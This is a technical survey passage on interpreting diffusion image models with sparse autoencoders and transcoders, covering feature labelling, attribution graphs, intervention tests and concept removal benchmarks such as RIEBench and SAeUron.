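A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network. It doesn't readily show how a feature there contributes to one several layers later, because the blocks' feed-forward networks (MLPs) combine their inputs nonlinearly. Mazur and colleagues replace each MLP with a transcoder, which is built like a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. Its sparse features therefore describe the MLP's computation. They trained 32 transcoders for the first 16 of FLUX.1 schnell's 57 blocks, with separate ones for image and text tokens. In a comparison at three layers, transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better.

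To trace a feature, they fix a prompt, a denoising step and a position, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they have for this input. With the set of active features also fixed, the target's score before the ReLU becomes a sum:

h* = b + Σ z_i w_i + (contributions from errors and inputs)

The constant b collects everything that doesn't depend on these sources. Each z_i is the strength of an earlier feature, and w_i is that feature's effect on the target per unit of strength, computed from gradients. For example, FLUX usually draws a red sign for the prompt "a white stop sign on the road". If a feature on the words "stop sign" had strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the "red" feature, and one on "white" had strength 3 and a weight of −0.4, they would contribute 2 and −1.2, for a net increase of 0.8 in the "red" feature. Repeating the calculation for the most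 important sources produces a graph of influences and takes about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics card.

The graphs change greatly over the four denoising steps. For 20 image-token features, the share of influence coming from text tokens fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. In a supporting intervention, suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. FLUX.1 dev showed a similar shift, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text still had 36% of the influence at the end.

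The stop sign also provides the best test of whether the graph is useful. Mazur and colleagues used eight prompts that ask for an object in an unusual colour, with 30 seeds each, and suppressed the "red" feature together with three text features. They chose the text features either from the graph or by simpler rules that use only activations. One annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

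| Features suppressed in Mazur and colleagues | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and the three with the most contrast to a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

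Features chosen using the graph did better on colour than features that are often active alongside "red", but not by a statistically significant margin. They also destroyed fewer objects. Of about 33 failures, 30 came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where the object disappeared with every seed. A strawberry may be harder to recognise without its red than a stop sign, which still has its shape and lettering.

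Graphs can also reveal features that a search by activation would miss. For "a baseball bat on a table", the graph included features for words such as "batter" and "glove", which are not active on the word "bat" by itself. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed these context features, 87.5% of pictures showed a bat-shaped object that was no longer identifiable as a bat, such as a plain stick. Suppressing the features for the bat itself had this effect in 27.1% of pictures. They found such cases by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, and kept the graphs that suggested something to test. The examples therefore show that a graph can lead to a working intervention, but not how often it will.

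The graphs recover much more of the computation for text than for images. After the constant is subtracted, features account for 84% of the score for targets among the text tokens, but only 46% for targets among the image tokens. For the image targets, another 30% comes from errors, meaning what the transcoders fail to reproduce and what the search leaves unexplored, and 12% comes directly from the noisy image and the prompt. Simplifying the graph loses the rest. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show that information passed from "stop sign" to a patch of the image, but not why the patch attended to those words. The graphs also stop at the sixteenth block and leave out the 41 blocks that follow.

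## Naming features and finding the feature for a given concept

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed features. A user may want to know what a given feature represents, or which features represent a given concept, such as "horse". *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) treats these as separate tasks. Naming every feature isn't enough to find the ones for a concept, because changing the features named "horse" may not remove horses from a picture, and features with other names may help produce them.

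### What a labeller looks at

Most labels start from the images that activate a feature most strongly. A picture of a bride on a beach also contains a veil, flowers and the sea, any of which could activate the feature, so labellers usually add a heat map of where it is active. They can also generate a picture from an empty prompt with only that feature switched on. This shows what the feature adds to a picture, which may differ from what activates it. For example, a feature that is active on empty tabletops might help to place a cup there.

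Surkov and colleagues automated the naming of features with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. For each feature, they gave it five unrelated images, then nine that activated the feature, ordered from weakest to strongest, with the inactive regions faded. The unrelated images should make the model less likely to name something that all the pictures share, and the ordering lets it compare weak and strong examples.

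The prompt produced usable labels for down.2.1 but not for the other three blocks, probably because the features of down.2.1 tend to be active on objects, which have ordinary names. In up.0.1, the block for colours and textures, a feature that stands for stripes might be active on a tiger's coat, and a model shown the coat may well label the feature "tiger". The contributions of mid.0 and up.0.0 are subtler and harder to put into words.

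### Images optimised for a feature

The images that activate a feature most strongly come from a fixed collection, and it may not be clear what they have in common. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) instead create a new image that activates the feature as strongly as possible. They pass a latent z through the denoising network, measure the feature's strength, and use the gradient to change z to increase it. After 100 rounds, which take about a minute on an A100 graphics card, the image decoder turns z into a picture. They use one U-Net layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on pictures in 50 artistic styles.

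A feature's role can differ between denoising steps, so one method counts how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each noise level, then uses up to three peaks in that count.

Without further help, the optimisation produces fine-grained noise that activates the feature but looks like nothing. It therefore starts from a picture generated with the feature's vector added. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski left this out, every feature they tested ended in noise. They also shift and rotate the latent slightly in each round, and penalise values that the image decoder rarely met in training:

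penalty = mean(max(0, |z| − 3)²)

A value of 2 adds nothing to this average, while 3.5 contributes 0.25 and 5 contributes 4.

The best example is a feature whose top images share no object or texture. The optimised pictures consistently show strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the top images have the same diagonal composition. Adding the feature's vector during generation instead gave grey-beige pictures with no clear diagonal. Another feature produced human figures at two of its three peaks and plain images at the third, so a feature's name may be right for only part of the denoising process.

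All of these judgements were made by eye, on a small number of features. The optimised images also push features far outside their normal range. The diagonal feature reached strengths of 7 to 10.6, while its maximum in ordinary use is 3 to 4. The results also depend on the settings. One feature gave a muddy, crowd-like texture until Szokalski and Modrzejewski shifted and rotated the latent more strongly, which produced cables instead. Cables also appear in the feature's top images, but that match is weaker evidence when people choose the settings by looking for a clear result. The method is most useful for suggesting a name when the top images don't suggest one.

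### Labels from steering

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labeled features by intervening on a model. They studied the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, rather than a diffusion model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one feature's vector at every position, and asked the attached language model to describe the image, using its answer as the label. They compared these labels with ones based on the five images that activate the feature most, and with ones from a combined method that gives the model those images while adding the vector.

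To test a label, they had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate pictures from it and measured how strongly those pictures activated the feature. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the feature more than a randomly chosen picture does (0.5 is chance).

| Labels in Ferrando and colleagues | AUROC, Gemma 3 | AUROC, InternVL3 | Background features labelled as animals, Gemma 3 |
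|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0 of 300 |
| Top images, inactive parts hidden | 0.723 | 0.768 | 23 of 300 |
| Top images with heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 | 125 of 300 |
| Combination, inactive parts hidden | 0.788 | 0.823 | 12 of 300 |
| Combination with heat maps | 0.838 | 0.833 | 116 of 300 |

Steering alone gives the worst labels, but using it together with the top images gives better labels than the top images alone in every case. Top-image labels were better when they resembled the steering label for the same feature, so comparing the two is an easy way to decide which labels to trust.

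The last column counts a mistake that Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias, in which the labeller names what usually appears next to the active region. For example, one feature was active on branches, but its label from the top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The 300 features are those whose steering and top-image labels differed most in how well they matched the active regions, so the counts don't show how common the mistake is overall. Steering has a count of zero because the definition treats its labels as correct, so it is more informative to compare hiding the inactive parts with drawing a heat map. Hiding the inactive parts prevents most of these mistakes, but on Gemma 3 it also lowers the AUROC, presumably because some features are hard to recognise without their surroundings.

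Many features still lacked a good label. Ferrando and colleagues picked the best of three labels for each of 7,690 features, but only about 5,000 of the chosen labels passed two fairly modest quality thresholds.

A diffusion model has no language model attached to describe what a vector does. The closest equivalent is to generate a picture with the vector added and have a vision-language model describe it. This would probably have failed for the diagonal feature, because the pictures it produced were grey-beige.

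### Asking questions about activations

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of the diffusion model generating it. Their system, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the activations of 1,024 image tokens into 64 vectors, which take the place of words in the input of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained this network and an adapter on the language model with about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated pictures. Training took about nine days on one A100 GPU, and they repeated it for each of three denoising steps.

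The test used 1,000 new generations, with 3,000 questions about details in the prompt and 3,000 about details that the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter. At step 6 of 28, DAO correctly answered 67% of the questions about open details and 55% of those about the prompt. A vision-language model that received the current estimate of the clean picture got 44% on open details and 24% on the prompt. DAO got 38% and 22% when it received activations from the wrong picture, so guessing accounts for much of its score on open details. An AI model judged the answers, and a second AI judge agreed with it on over 90% of DAO's answers, but nobody compared their verdicts with human judgement.

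As a further test, Yamamoto and colleagues trained adapters on the diffusion model so that DAO would give a chosen answer, such as that the picture is a pencil sketch. They limited how much the pictures could change. Averaged over eight attributes, the chosen attribute appeared in 41% of pictures under the tightest limit and 81% under the loosest, compared with 17% and 76% for Concept Sliders. DAO's answers therefore depend on something in the activations that also affects the picture. However, the researchers chose each method's strength on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for scoring.

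DAO describes a whole map of activations and doesn't name individual features. A correct answer may be an inference from other information in the activations. For example, if they reveal a beach at sunset, a language model can predict that the light is orange. A wrong answer may mean either that the information is absent or that DAO can't extract it.

### How labels go wrong

A label can be too narrow, as "tuxedo" would have been for the feature on the sloth's suit, or "unicorn" for the attention heads that affect horns. We can catch this by testing the feature on closely related concepts, such as other costumes or other horns.

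An overly broad label is harder to notice because it fits every example. In the layer that Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied, the images that most activated one channel were all of dogs, cats and bears, which suggests the label "animal". Images optimised to activate the channel showed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. If the channel responds to these parts, the label "animal" wrongly predicts that it will be active on a jellyfish. Pictures of animals without these parts are therefore useful tests of the label.

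Some labels fit only the images that activate a feature most strongly. In the SDXL Turbo autoencoders with k = 10, the average feature is active at about 750,000 positions in the training data, so a labeller who sees nine images knows almost nothing about the rest. A feature that is strongest on tuxedos, for example, may respond weakly to any dark cloth. Sampling images from the whole range of activation strengths helps, as long as the weak examples are really weak. Examples also need to come from the whole range of denoising steps, since the human-figure feature produced no figure at one of its activation peaks.

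A correct label can still mislead if several features each cover part of a concept. A dictionary might have one feature for horses' heads, another for their legs and a third for their coats. Each could fairly be labelled "horse", but removing one would leave most of the animal. Even with better labels, someone who wants to remove horses has to find the whole set.

### From a concept to a set of features

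Baker's method, Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification (ESSI), looks for the smallest set of features that identifies a concept. Baker tested it on 20 kinds of objects, including horses, towers and flames, using SDXL Turbo and the autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues had trained.

For each object, ESSI generates 25 pictures from prompts such as "a horse in the jungle" and records the activations. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the horse in each picture, and a position counts as "horse" if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline.

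ESSI then ranks the features by how much more they contribute to horses than to other objects:

score = (share of total feature strength on horses) − (share on other objects)

If a feature supplies 12% of the total strength inside the horse outlines and 2% inside the outlines of the other objects, its score is 0.10. The score excludes everything outside the outlines so that jungle features don't rank highly just because they appear in the same pictures.

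ESSI next chooses how many of the top features to keep. It trains a simple classifier to separate horse positions from the other positions in the same pictures, first with all 5,120 features and then with only the top k. It looks for the smallest k, up to 64, whose classifier reaches 95% of the full classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures. If the full classifier is right 90% of the time, the target is 85.5%. ESSI finds k by binary search, which takes about six classifiers. For example, if 32 features are enough and 16 are not, it tries 24 next. The search relies on accuracy not falling as features are added.

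Because the search relies on plain accuracy, it may stop with too few features when the object is small. If horses cover only 10% of the positions, a classifier that always predicts "no horse" is right 90% of the time, which would meet the target even if the full classifier reached 94%.

To remove the concept, ESSI replaces the strength z of each selected feature with

z′ = γ μ z

where μ is the feature's average strength over the concept's pictures and γ is zero or negative. If z is 2, μ is 0.1 and γ is −10, the new strength is −2, which pushes the activation away from the concept. ESSI chooses the weakest γ at which a classifier trained on the raw activations still recognises no more than 5% of the horse positions it had recognised before. To insert the concept into another picture, it adds the selected features' vectors inside the outline of the object already there, at a strength chosen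 in a similar way.

Baker compared ESSI with four other methods on the same autoencoders. SAeUron uses a similar ranking without the outlines, then generates pictures to test many combinations of feature count and strength. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly trains a classifier and drops the features with the smallest weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best classifier that uses only a given number of features, up to eight. The fourth method is *CASL*. A classifier judged the pictures. "Automatic" strengths come from the classifiers on activations, while "searched" strengths are found by generating pictures at several strengths.

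| Method in Baker | Target removed, automatic | Other objects kept, automatic | Target removed, searched | Other objects kept, searched | Insertion score, automatic | Insertion score, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 67.6% | 99.0% | 82.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| SAeUron | 72.2% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 66.8% | 99.2% | 69.4% | 99.6% | 2.48 | 2.52 |
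| Optimal sparse probing | 67.8% | 98.1% | 61.5% | 99.3% | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| CASL, same block | 28.5% | 72.2% | 19.1% | 81.2% | 0.54 | 0.51 |

SAeUron removes objects best, perhaps because it selects features by their effect on finished pictures. ESSI uses less computation, selecting features with about 28 trillion operations per concept, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron. But ESSI's best results use strengths found by a search, which adds another 31 quadrillion operations. With the search included, ESSI uses about one-eighth as many operations as SAeUron.

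Scores vary widely between objects. With searched strengths, ESSI's average over the two removal measures was a perfect 1.00 for both frogs and waterfalls, but only 0.51 for humans. Leaving every picture unchanged would score about 0.5, and SAeUron scored 0.87 for humans. Baker notes that some concepts may not be represented by just a few features. ESSI also can't choose which block to use. These results all come from down.2.1, where its average score was 0.91, compared with 0.71 to 0.85 in the other three blocks.

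The insertion score is harder to interpret. It divides the absolute change in the classifier's score for the inserted object by the average absolute change for the other 19 objects, so a fall counts as much as a rise. A score of 2.64 means that the edit changed the intended object's score by more than the average for the other objects. It does not measure how often a recognisable horse appeared.

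### Building the names into the training

*CASL* brings human-defined concepts into a second stage of training. It first trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activations of a frozen U-net. As Baker describes the next stage, it learns a linear map for each concept, from the feature strengths to a change in the block's output. The training uses a directional CLIP loss like the one Kwon and colleagues used in h-space. The feature with the largest weights in this map becomes the concept's feature, and an intervention tests it:

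h′ = h + α z_j w_j

Here z_j is the feature's strength and w_j is the vector the map has learned for it. *CASL* presents this intervention as a causal probe rather than an editing tool. Because w_j comes from training on the concept and not from the autoencoder's dictionary, success with w_j is weaker evidence about the feature than success with the feature's own dictionary vector would be.

The formula may also explain why CASL did so badly at insertion in Baker's test, where it scored 0.00 for 13 of the 20 objects. If the feature is inactive, z_j is zero, so changing α has no effect. But this was a hard test for CASL, which its developers had evaluated on facial attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. Baker used varied objects in a one-step model, and had to choose the optimiser, learning rate and length of training because the original paper didn't give them. CASL did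 not transfer to this set-up, but the test doesn't measure how well it works on faces.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) name the features before training. They list concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback" and reserve ten numbers for each. These numbers are zero for every prompt without the concept and take the same learned values for every prompt with it. Training adjusts those values and a decoder to reconstruct the text encoder's output for about 1,500 prompts. Training takes 12 minutes on one graphics card.

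El Harzli and colleagues swapped the values for one hair colour with those for another, and the hair changed correctly in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, including pictures of combinations absent from the training prompts. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes change too. The method can't discover a concept that nobody listed. A name fixed in advance can also be wrong. For example, if every "on horseback" prompt also mentions a hat, the ten numbers may represent both.

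### Searching with a question

DAO can be used to search for a concept without a dictionary. Yamamoto and colleagues take two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door, and ask DAO about that attribute. They then use gradients to estimate how much each of 1,375 components of the diffusion model, mostly attention heads, contributes to the difference between DAO's answers. Swapping the outputs of the top four components between the two generations changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 8% for four random components. Swapping the top 32 changed it in 86% of cases, compared with 13% for 32 random components. The tests covered five attributes, with 16 pairs of prompts for each.

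Some of the top components are important for almost any picture. For example, the feed-forward network in the first block scored highly for every attribute. To test whether the other components were specific to one attribute, Yamamoto and colleagues trained adapters on just eight components at a time to produce a given attribute. Averaged over four attributes, this succeeded in 34% of pictures when they used the components found for that attribute, 17% when they used those found for a different one, and 8% when they used random ones.

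## Testing whether a feature causes what its name says

To label a feature is to predict how changing it will affect the picture. If a feature stands for tuxedos, strengthening it should add or exaggerate a tuxedo, weakening it should remove the tuxedo, and the rest of the picture should stay roughly the same. Surkov and colleagues checked such predictions on SDXL Turbo, first by changing single features and looking at the pictures, then by computing automatic scores over many features and prompts.

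### Three ways to change a feature

Scaling changes a feature only where it is already active. If s is the feature's strength at a position and v is its vector, the new activation there is

h′ = h + β s v

If a "tuxedo" feature has a strength of 2 on the lapels, 0.5 on the sleeves and 0 elsewhere, setting β to −1 subtracts exactly the feature's contribution, and setting it to 1 doubles that contribution. Surkov and colleagues used −6 and 6 on the sloth picture. They describe −6 as turning the feature off, but in this example it would change the strengths to −10 and −2.5, and the autoencoder never produces negative strengths in normal use.

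At this setting, features in block down.2.1 removed the people in the background, the umbrellas and some of the strings of lights. One feature active on the clothing changed the type of suit. This fits the label "tuxedo" better than "suit", because a feature for suits should have made the suit disappear. In up.0.0, six of the nine most active features had the expected effect.

Painting adds the vector at a fixed strength wherever the user chooses:

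h′ = h + a m v

The mask m is 1 inside the painted region and 0 outside it. The feature doesn't have to be active in that region already, so painting tests whether the vector can produce the concept where the model hadn't put it, such as a collar on a bare neck. A failure is harder to interpret, because features of up.0.0 seem to work only where they fit the rest of the picture. A feature that does nothing when painted on a bare wall may still have the right name.

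The remaining intervention switches a feature on by itself, with an empty prompt. It discards everything the block would have added to the running representation D and adds only the feature's vector, at every position:

D_out = D_in + γ k μ v

Here μ is the feature's average strength when it is active, k is the number of features normally active together, and γ adjusts the result. With μ at 3, k at 10 and γ at 1, the vector has a strength of 30. The factor k makes up for the missing features but probably overcorrects. Ten perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector only about 3.2 times as long as each one (the square root of 10), so the block's update may be about three times its usual length.

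When a feature is turned on with an empty prompt, the prompt can't explain what appears in the picture. But the other blocks still run, and with the seed that Surkov and colleagues used, the empty prompt alone produces something like a painting of green and brown nature. Greenery in such a picture is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does. For mid.0 and up.0.0, they left out the empty-prompt pictures because the images were hard to relate to anything.

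All three interventions need an adjustment when the model uses guidance. SDXL Turbo normally runs without it, so adding the vector once per step is enough. In SDXL, guidance amplifies only the difference between the two runs, so a vector added in both has little effect, as with the tiger texture. Adding the vector in the prompted run and subtracting it in the other makes the feature part of that difference. If the vector shifts a noise prediction by g, the guided prediction then shifts by (1 + 2w) g, compared with g when it is added in both. So strengths from two experiments are comparable only if both handled guidance the same way.

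### RIEBench: moving features between two pictures

Examples of single features are easy to cherry-pick, so Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure how well features can transfer a visual difference from one image to another. Its prompts come from PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images covering ten types of edit. *Direct Inversion* (2023) introduced PIE-Bench to compare editing methods.

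In one pair of prompts, the first asks for a cute little bunny with big eyes and the second asks for a cute little pig with big eyes. The model generates both pictures from the same starting noise, so most differences between them come from the one changed word. The pig picture is the source, which supplies features, and the bunny picture is the target, which receives them. A segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, outlines the two animals.

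The program then averages each feature's strength inside each outline and over the denoising steps, and ranks the features by

score = (share of total strength in the source) − (share of total strength in the target)

Suppose there are only three features, for snouts, eyes and long ears. Their average activations are (6, 3, 1) in the pig and (1, 3, 6) in the bunny. Both sets add up to 10, so the shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Subtracting the bunny's shares from the pig's gives scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The program generates the bunny again from the same noise, adding the snout feature and subtracting the ear feature. It doesn't change the eye feature, because that feature's share is the same in both animals.

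To delete an object, the program compares the area inside the object's outline with the rest of the picture, then subtracts the object's features and adds those of the surroundings. A change of style has no object to outline, so the program averages over the whole picture.

Surkov and colleagues scored the result by its CLIP similarity to the edit prompt and its LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture. They varied the number of features and their strength, and plotted one score against the other. The better method has the higher CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS distance. They checked every pair by hand and kept those in which both pictures and both outlines were right, which left 296 pairs across nine types of edit, from 20 for pose to 47 for style.

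They compared features from the k = 160 autoencoders with two alternatives. One moves single neurons in the feed-forward layers, which contain 51,200 neurons per block. The other, plain steering, uses no dictionary. It adds the block's whole update from inside the pig's outline and subtracts the whole update from inside the bunny's.

Features did better than both alternatives for every type of edit except deleting objects. But Surkov and colleagues also call plain steering "highly effective", and note that neurons cover a good range of the two scores. As they moved more features at a strength of 1, the edits approached those of plain steering, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. We would expect this because the features add up to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the update. The practical advantage of a dictionary is that we can move only part of the difference between two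 pictures.

RIEBench doesn't test whether a feature's label is correct. The program chooses features by their numbers, often more than a hundred at a time, without anyone needing to know what they represent. A good result shows that the features carry visual content that affects the picture, but a feature labelled "snout" could contribute to that result even if it represents pink skin.

### Scores for specificity, sensitivity and causal effect

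To test the features and their labels more directly, Surkov and colleagues calculated four scores for down.2.1, the only block for which GPT-4o had produced usable labels. The table gives each score's average over features and any low or high reference values the paper reports.

| Score for down.2.1 in Surkov and colleagues | Features | Low reference | High reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.76 | 0.57 (random images) | 0.89 (images from the same prompt) |
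| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.06 (random baseline) | – |
| Match between label and activating images | 0.21 | 0.12 (random images) | 0.25 (images generated from the label) |
| Match between label and images made by the feature alone | 0.19 | – | – |

To measure specificity, they drew ten images from the 5% that activated a feature most and averaged the CLIP similarity between every pair. The average was 0.76 for features and 0.65 for neurons. On a scale from 0% for random images to 100% for images from one prompt, features reach 59% and neurons 25%. The gap is much smaller in mid.0, with 0.70 for features and 0.67 for neurons.

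This score has two weaknesses. It uses only strong activations, so a feature that also responds weakly to many unrelated things can get a high score. It also compares whole images by their content, so a feature for diagonal composition could score badly even if it is perfectly consistent. A feature that is active on the sand in beach pictures may score well because all the pictures also contain the sea.

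To measure sensitivity, they took the 100 prompts closest in wording to each feature's label and counted how many of the resulting pictures activated the feature in at least one position. The average was 60%. It fell to 40% when the feature had to cover more than 10% of the picture, and to 27% when it had to cover more than 30%. A small object such as a brooch can't cover that much, so the stricter thresholds understate the sensitivity of some features. Sensitivity also varied widely between features, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

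Sensitivity may be low because the feature misses part of its concept, because the label is wrong, or because the model failed to draw what the prompt asked for. Only the first is a flaw in the feature. A person could distinguish the last cause from the other two by checking which of the 100 pictures contain the concept.

The label match is the CLIP similarity between a feature's label and the images that activate it strongly. CLIP similarities between images and text are usually low. The label match here is 0.21, and even pictures generated from the label reach only 0.25. Vague labels are a problem for this score. GPT-4o labelled one feature "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and another "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", and it is much less clear what the second should look like.

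For the last score, which tests causation, Surkov and colleagues switched on each feature with an empty prompt and compared the resulting picture with the feature's label. The score was 0.19, nearly as high as for images that activate the feature naturally. GPT-4o wrote the labels without being given the empty-prompt pictures, so the match is good evidence that many features of down.2.1 produce roughly what their labels describe.

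The baseline of 0.12 comes from random images, which differ from empty-prompt pictures in many ways. A better baseline would compare each label with the empty-prompt pictures of other features, which would show how much of the 0.19 depends on having the right feature. The 0.19 is also an average, so it doesn't show which features fail, and anyone who plans to use a particular feature still has to test it.

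### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo do

Surkov and colleagues tentatively suggest that the four blocks have different roles, with down.2.1 determining the overall composition, up.0.0 adding details, and up.0.1 filling in colour, texture and style. They are less sure about mid.0, whose features often seem to encode position, such as the left border of the main object.

The evidence for up.0.1 is the most consistent. Its features were active on more uniformly coloured regions than the features of the other blocks. The pictures its features produced with an empty prompt had the highest CLIP similarity to the word "texture", at 0.20, against 0.14 to 0.18 for the other blocks. Photographs of real textures scored only 0.18, so the score is a rough measure. In SDXL, features of up.0.1 began to take effect at later denoising steps than those of down.2.1, which fits the idea that style forms after composition.

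Surkov and colleagues also scaled features and measured how much pixels changed inside and outside the area where each feature was active, on a scale from 0 to 765. With β at 10, features of up.0.1 changed pixels by 99 inside and 35 outside, while features of down.2.1 changed them by 129 and 106. (The table's caption reverses the two columns, but only the order used here agrees with the paper's text.) A block that controls composition should affect the whole picture, so the result for down.2.1 fits its supposed role.

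RIEBench supports these roles only in part. Surkov and colleagues counted how often the ranking selected features from each block. For changes of colour, material, background and style, most came from up.0.1, as expected. For the other types of edit, up.0.0 was the most important block, and the ranking rarely selected features from down.2.1. This surprised Surkov and colleagues because changing down.2.1's features by hand had such strong effects. The result for pose is especially hard to reconcile with the proposed roles, since whether a dog is lying down or jumping is surely part of the composition, although this category has only 20 pairs.

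The benchmark's design may explain this. The two pictures in a pair start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so their composition may be almost identical. Features that differ little between the two pictures score near zero, even if they matter a lot to both. The counts also measure how often the ranking selected a feature, not how much that feature changed the picture. Baker measures that change more directly, by testing the same selected features on both removing and inserting objects.

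The names of the roles also vary somewhat. In their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues label down.2.1 "Change style / add object", although the paper calls up.0.1 the style block. Both descriptions can be true, because a cartoon look affects the shapes of things as well as their surfaces. The blocks' roles are safer as a guide to where to search for a feature than as evidence of what it means.

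### Removing a concept

Removal is a demanding test because the prompt still includes the concept. If weakening the "cat" features stops the model from drawing a cat when the prompt includes "cat", those features must strongly influence whether cats appear. The test also checks whether weakening them leaves everything else intact.

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) ran this test on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was fine-tuned on 20 kinds of objects and 50 styles. They trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles, each on activations from a different U-Net block across all 50 denoising steps. Both have 20,480 features, with k = 32.

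Their ranking resembles RIEBench's, but it compares pictures of the concept with pictures of all the other concepts, separately at each step. Wherever a top feature's strength is above its average over all the pictures, they multiply it by γμ, where γ is negative and μ is the feature's average strength on pictures of the concept.

One feature with γ at −1 was enough for styles. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned both the number of features and γ. Cats needed one feature with γ at −15, while waterfalls needed 30 features with γ at −30.

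The benchmark's classifiers scored the results. The table compares SAeUron with two methods that change the model's weights. SalUn retrains the weights that matter most for the concept, and UCE rewrites the cross-attention weights with a formula. The SalUn and UCE figures come from the benchmark's own tests.

| Results in Cywiński and Deja (%) | SAeUron | SalUn | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style removed | 95.8 | 86.3 | 98.4 |
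| Other styles kept | 99.1 | 90.4 | 60.2 |
| Objects kept | 99.4 | 95.1 | 47.7 |
| Object removed | 78.8 | 86.9 | 94.3 |
| Other objects kept | 95.5 | 96.4 | 39.4 |
| Styles kept | 95.6 | 99.6 | 34.7 |

"Removed" means only that the classifier no longer recognised the target, so a ruined picture counts as a success. The other rows are therefore necessary. UCE, for example, removed objects most often, but afterwards the classifier recognised the other objects in only 39% of cases. *CASL* combines the intended change and the preservation of other attributes into one number, the Editing Precision Ratio. This is convenient for ranking methods, but it helps to see the two parts separately when testing a feature.

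The evidence that single features match their names is strong for styles and more mixed for objects. Removing one feature removed the style and little else, and adding the selected features to an empty prompt produced the right style in the five examples shown. With objects, about a fifth of the pictures still contained a recognisable target even after tuning.

The test also favoured the autoencoders because their training prompts covered the same objects and styles that it used. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only half of the styles, it could still remove unfamiliar ones, but much less well. It removed just 51% of them, and the classifier recognised the styles that should have remained in only 67% of cases.

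They also removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found exposed body parts 743 times in the original model's pictures and 18 times after the removal. The quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. A separate test used 143 prompts that make the original model produce nudity. After the removal, none of them did, and 1.4% did once an automatic attack had optimised their wording. With ESD, a method based on fine-tuning, 20% of the prompts produced nudity before the attack and 76% after it, so ESD had mostly stopped ordinary prompts from producing nudity without removing the concept from the model.

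The same attack appeared to succeed much more often on removed objects because of how success was measured. When the object is gone and nothing replaces it, a classifier that has to choose one of 20 objects answers almost at random and sometimes picks the target by chance. The pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name barely rose, from 0.233 to 0.240.

Removal failed for abstract concepts such as hate and harassment. A detector judged 46.9% of the model's pictures inappropriate before the removal and 44.6% after it. For violence, the share rose slightly, from 46.3% to 46.9%. Cywiński and Deja think removal failed because their features stand for visible things such as ears and whiskers. Violent scenes may have no visible part in common.

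### Edits that spill over, move the object or overshoot

An edit can change the wrong thing because two concepts share a feature. When Cywiński and Deja removed dogs, images of cats also got worse, and removing cats made images of dogs worse. The ranking had selected the same feature for both animals during the first ten of 100 denoising steps, and a heat map showed that it was active on the animals' heads. In later steps, the selected features were active on one animal and weak or inactive on the other. The shared feature should therefore be named something like "animal head", at least early in the process.

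Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, try to prevent such damage by removing only features that are unique to the target. They work in the text encoder, where "nudity" and "person" share features related to the human body. If "nudity" activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and "person" activates 2 and 4, their method removes only 1 and 3. The result depends on which concepts are listed for protection, and the remaining shared features may be enough for the model to generate the target again.

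The method also has a gate that applies the intervention only to prompts that seem to contain the target concept. This is sensible in a product, but it complicates the test. If other concepts are unaffected, that may be because the gate blocked the intervention rather than because the features are specific to the target. Testing the features themselves would require turning the gate off.

The opposite problem occurs when the dictionary splits one concept across many features, so removing a few of them leaves the concept recognisable. *SAEmnesia* uses labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature, and reports a 9.22% improvement over the best earlier method based on sparse autoencoders. As with other supervised methods, the labels partly shape each feature, so the method's success tells us less about how the original model represents the concept.

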